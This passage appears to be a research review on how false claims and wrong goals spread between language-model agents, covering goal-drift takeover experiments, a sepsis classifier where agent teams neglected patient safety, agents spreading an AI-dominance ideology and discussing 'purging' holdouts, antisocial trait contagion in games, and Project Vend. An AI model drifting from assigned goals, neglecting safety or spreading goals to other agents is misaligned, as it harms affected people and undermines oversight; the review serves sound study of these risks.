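The lowest-token setting achieves most of the benefit with about 1.7 times the tokens of self-review. Checking everything uses 4.5 times as many as self-review and adds five percentage points. Some tests went worse than the average, and in one LangGraph test the lowest-token setting succeeded in only 58% of runs. Two existing safeguards kept the false claim out in more than three-quarters of runs, but largely by halting the work. Only 11% and 16% of their runs produced usable output.

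Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the program to see which ones mattered. Without any protection, 2% of final outputs were free of the false claim. When the program could detect false claims but not block them or send them back, the figure was 3%, so detection alone made almost no difference. Without screening and verification, it was 14%. The record of sources thus works mainly because the program can check claims against a knowledge base, which the researchers built. A similar program at the mail-order firm could check A's claims about the database against the manual. To check A's claims about the purpose of the job, it would need the firm to state that purpose.

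The remedy's results are further evidence that the growth condition is a poor guide to short runs. In LangGraph, the least resource-intensive setting cut the fitted adoption rate from 0.42 to 0.07 and final coverage from 80% to 18%. The team was still above the threshold, so by the model's criterion the claim should have kept spreading, but it spread too slowly to reach most agents before the work ended.

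Another use of the record is to find the agent that went wrong. Yu and colleagues compare each agent's decline with the decline that other agents' messages would explain, then pick the agent with the largest unexplained decline. In tests where they had disabled one agent, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. They also used related estimates to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. Compared with giving the team no documents, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens.

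## Whether wrong goals pass between language-model agents

A false claim about a database can spread because most agents have no information of their own to check it against. Goals may be harder to corrupt because each agent's system prompt usually states the job. That statement stays the same whatever the other agents believe, and an agent can consult it at every step without asking them.

Suppose the mail-order firm had told all three agents to "merge each pair of duplicates and keep both order histories", and A deleted records anyway. B might treat such a clear instruction as −10 in log-odds (base 2), or about 1,000 to 1 against deletion being the goal. A's files would add 3, leaving B at −7, a probability below 1%. B would keep merging, so C would see one colleague deleting records and the other merging them. Even if C saw both deleting, and naively counted each set of files as separate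 evidence, it would reach only −4, or about 6%. C would need to see four colleagues deleting before it favoured deletion.

In the original example, the anchor was worth only −2 because the firm had merely asked the agents to "clean up" the records. Delegation can also weaken an anchor. An agent that receives its subtask from a coordinator may know only the coordinator's interpretation of the job, and if that interpretation is wrong, the agent's instructions contain the mistake.

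An agent can also drift from its objective during a long task of hundreds of steps. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the text the agent later works from. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the model no longer connects it to the thing it applies to. For example, B might still have "keep both order histories" in its context but fail to apply it to the record it is editing.

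### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal when it takes over work that served a different one. They placed a language-model agent in a simulated hedge fund and told it in the system prompt to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions. Each quarter, the agent received a budget and chose among stocks, but it could not serve both profit and the environment. News reports and emails pressed it to care about emissions, and it received praise if it began to.

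They measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total budget

Drift is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if all of it serves the other goal. A fund with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. The measure depends only on current holdings, so an agent can get back to 0 by moving all its money into the right stocks.

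Menon and colleagues ran the experiments between December 2025 and February 2026. Under pressure alone, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while drift in all the newer models stayed at or close to 0 for 30 steps. The researchers then had each newer model continue the same drifted GPT-4o-mini run for 10 more steps, with profit still the goal in the system prompt.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before acting, usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Results for most models varied a lot from run to run, so small differences in context apparently mattered.

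In a second test, the right goal changed partway through. The agent had to minimise emissions until the fund's total fell below a threshold, notice this for itself, and then switch to profit. The newer models consistently noticed the change when they worked from the start. In the takeover version, GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and 10 more steps before a newer model replaced it.

In a third test, each model continued from a record of its own actions. It pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without sending a message about the change. The table shows which models consistently reached the right goal.

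| Model | Takeover under pressure | Takeover after a 16-step first phase | Takeover after a 32-step first phase | Own goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
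| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

The last column tests the anchor most directly. Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B had a clear, current instruction but kept following 15 steps of their own earlier work. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the instruction. In one run, it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and began selling its high-emission stocks.

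### Naming the right goal without pursuing it

Many of the models that failed after a takeover were still tracking the goal. In the goal-switching runs, most put each new budget into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Qwen3-235B did the same in a run with no takeover. It correctly stated that profit was now the only objective and described two of its holdings as "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

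Belief updating alone doesn't explain this. An agent that states the right goal has presumably given it a high probability, so the failure comes between the belief and the action. If B behaved like this, the firm could convince it that the job was merging, and B would merge every new pair without undoing A's deletions. Repeating the goal would achieve little, so the firm would have to tell B to restore the lost histories.

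Some of these agents may have misunderstood what the instruction covered. Menon and colleagues compared two versions of the system prompt, one of which stated that the budget the agent had to use included existing investments. GPT-5-mini struggled without this sentence but succeeded consistently with it. In the other models, drift fell slightly or hardly changed, except in standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it rose marginally. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the drift in GPT-5-mini but not much in the other models.

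Menon and colleagues also tested whether some models drift because they give too little weight to the system prompt in general. They had the system prompt ask for profit and the user's first message ask for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, consistent with their other results. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, even though it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user. So a model can rank its instructions properly and still drift when it is given a record of past actions.

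The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to put the sickest first. Drift was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well. In the goal-switching version, only Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully.

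Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The queue may also have been easier to correct because treated patients leave it, whereas an unwanted stock stays until the agent sells it. The goal itself complicates the comparison, because an agent that moves a dying uninsured patient forward may be objecting to its instructions, which would reflect its preferences rather than its beliefs.

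In all these takeovers, influence could pass only from GPT-4o-mini to its successor, because GPT-4o-mini's record was fixed and it never saw what the successor did. The study therefore shows inheritance, not mutual amplification. The successor also continued the record in GPT-4o-mini's place, so it may have treated the record as its own past work. B reads A's files as a colleague's work, which B might find easier to doubt.

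No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests with models from late 2026. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studies deliberate inheritance, in which an agent that cannot itself achieve a misaligned goal writes the goal into memory for a later agent to act on. There too, the influence runs from the earlier agent to the later one.

### When the anchor is a role

An agent can also follow its own instructions so closely that it neglects the team's goal. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, define goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In their example, a verifier meant to let through only reliable answers keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough, and the team may fail a task it had solved.

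Their remedy is a steering agent that knows the overall goal, reads what each agent hands to the next, and can add a note or send the work back. They tested it on a team of five agents, built on small models, that answered search questions. When an untrained model steered at every handoff, the team's average score fell from 42.5 to 35.3 out of 100, and turns per task rose from 9 to 24. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning, its steering at every handoff raised the score to 47.8. Evidently the steering agent needed to learn when not to intervene, as well as know the team's goal.

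Much stronger models have a related problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to build a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No classifier could meet both goals, so each run showed which one the models prioritized. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coders, who could not message one another.

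With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's classifiers than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's result on one task is therefore a poor guide to its result on another.

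The researchers attribute the sepsis gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished classifier, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. Sonnet had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgments, although it had to support every positive one with a quotation. The same behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task.

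These teams could fail without any member holding a false belief about the joint goal. The coders wrote their own modules, and no agent took responsibility for the safety of the whole system. This is almost the reverse of premise 1, because the agents paid too little attention to the joint goal rather than inferring it too readily from one another. More communication did not reliably help. A group chat narrowed the sepsis gap for some models, but peer review did not close it, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

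In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification for everyone to read, and one coder was made responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. The specification alone hardly affected whether agents tested for harm, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own modules. At the mail-order firm, the equivalent would be to tell all three agents the full purpose of the job and let one of them repair the others' work.

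### One agent that pushes its goal on the others

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) come closer to the loop by placing one agent with a foreign goal in a team that could reply to it. Six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent's system prompt gave it an ideology and told it to spread that ideology by direct message. The ideologies ranged from concern for whales to the belief that AI should dominate humans. To make the prompts persuasive, the researchers had another model rewrite them over several generations and kept the versions that spread best.

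An agent counted as converted only if the notes it kept for its future self clearly advocated the ideology. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideologies spread more widely. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents stopped developing their assigned software and began writing code to translate whale calls. Adoption was low when the first agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to pass the idea on.

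Some agents that started without the ideology recruited one another, so influence did pass back and forth. When the ideology was harmful, they also discussed isolating or "purging" colleagues who had not joined. The researchers recorded only whether each agent had adopted the goal by the end, so the experiment shows that the goal spread, but not whether the agents amplified it.

The anchor mattered in a second experiment, where agents met in pairs and lost their memory between meetings. Each agent could edit a file of standing instructions that became part of its system prompt at the next meeting, so it could make a passing influence last by writing it into its own anchor. For goals that involved a specific action, such as creating a file with an advertisement in it, agents that had written the goal into their standing instructions converted their next partner 55% of the time. Agents that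 had saved the goal in some other file did so only 17% of the time, mostly because they did not pass the goal on.

Agents with no defined role were the easiest to convert. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mainly by distracting those that already had the goal. Adding a warning about self-spreading ideas to their instructions made agents almost completely immune, and many persuaded the partner trying to convert them to delete the goal from its own file.

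The content of an ideology often changed as it passed from agent to agent. One began as American technological dominance and became, several agents later, a concern for the Linux computers that the agents ran on. The versions that survived intact usually included orders to copy them word for word. An honest misreading of an instruction has no such orders, so it might well fade or change in a long chain of agents.

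In other ways, the experiment may understate the risk from an honest mistake. A mistake such as deleting duplicates to clean up a database can look reasonable, whereas an ideology about whales plainly has nothing to do with a coding project. A better test of the argument would give one agent a plausible misreading of a shared instruction, let the whole team exchange messages, and track each member's confidence. No published experiment seems to have done this.

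### Contagion in games

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) measured agents' traits, but not their beliefs about a goal, before and after the agents interacted. Three agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt or Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way. In each round, the agents exchanged short messages and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent.

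In some games, all three had the same default prompt, which described them as competitive players. In the mixed games, one had the default prompt, one also had to value the well-being of others, and the third had orders to win by any means, including deception. Chang and colleagues gave the default player the same yes/no questionnaires before and after play. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, across four antisocial traits: believing that the end justifies the means, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and willingness to manipulate people. The last two columns show results for mixed games with interventions at every turn.

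| Model | Three default players | Mixed players | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |

Two of the models became more antisocial even when nobody had malicious orders, so part of the change came from playing a competitive game. The extra change in the mixed games is a better estimate of contagion. It was about 25 points for Llama, 9 for DeepSeek and only 1 or 2 for the others. Even that may include a sensible response to being cheated, since defecting against a partner who defects is good play in the prisoner's dilemma. A player that has just learned this may answer questions about trust differently.

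Repeating the system prompt made the default player more antisocial, when it should have strengthened the anchor. Chang and colleagues explain that a prompt captures only part of how a model behaves and leaves out traits the model already has, such as agreeableness. In the last column, they therefore added statements that matched the model's answers before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness. This did better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of the 40 comparisons they counted. The prompt's wording probably matters too, because it described the player as competitive, so each repetition was a reminder to compete. The result doesn't show that reminding a cooperative team of a clear joint goal would backfire.

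### Two agents running a shop

Experiments last minutes or hours, while companies may leave agents working together for months. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), about a small office shop run by AI agents, is one of the few first-hand accounts of a long deployment. Claudius, a version of Claude, ordered goods, set prices and served customers. In the second phase, Anthropic added an agent called Seymour Cash as chief executive. It ran on the same model as Claudius, set targets for it and discussed strategy with it in a shared channel.

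Staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents, Cash and Claudius, had chatted all night and moved on from business to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an ultimate final achievement after 12 hours and 47 minutes, along with an infinite sales pipeline. Claudius called this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement" and replied with a longer list of similar claims. Each agent endorsed and enlarged the other's claims, making this the clearest case of mutual reinforcement in these sources.

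It is less clear that they were reinforcing a wrong goal. Nobody measured what either agent believed Anthropic wanted, and the shop's results were improving over this period. Anthropic compares the episode to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", a tendency it had already documented in Claude 4 models. Papadopoulos and colleagues list the same state among the patterns that appear when a model talks to itself. Two copies of a model could therefore reach this state because of how they converse, without inferring anything about their task.

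The shop offers better evidence on premise 5. Anthropic hoped that Cash, the chief executive, would stop Claudius from being too generous, and discounts did fall by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase in advance, neither agent saw a problem until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes the agents' shared blind spots to their running on the same model.

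Wall Street Journal reporters later ran the shop in their newsroom. In their account, republished by To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, and the reporters staged a successful boardroom coup against Cash. The pressure came from people trying to mislead the agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas but no sign that any were very successful. No first-hand account of a deployment seems to document agents making one another more confident of a wrong goal.

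Anthropic eventually dealt with the all-night conversations by giving Cash firmer instructions. A third agent, which made custom clothing and other merchandise, worked out better than the chief executive. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's.
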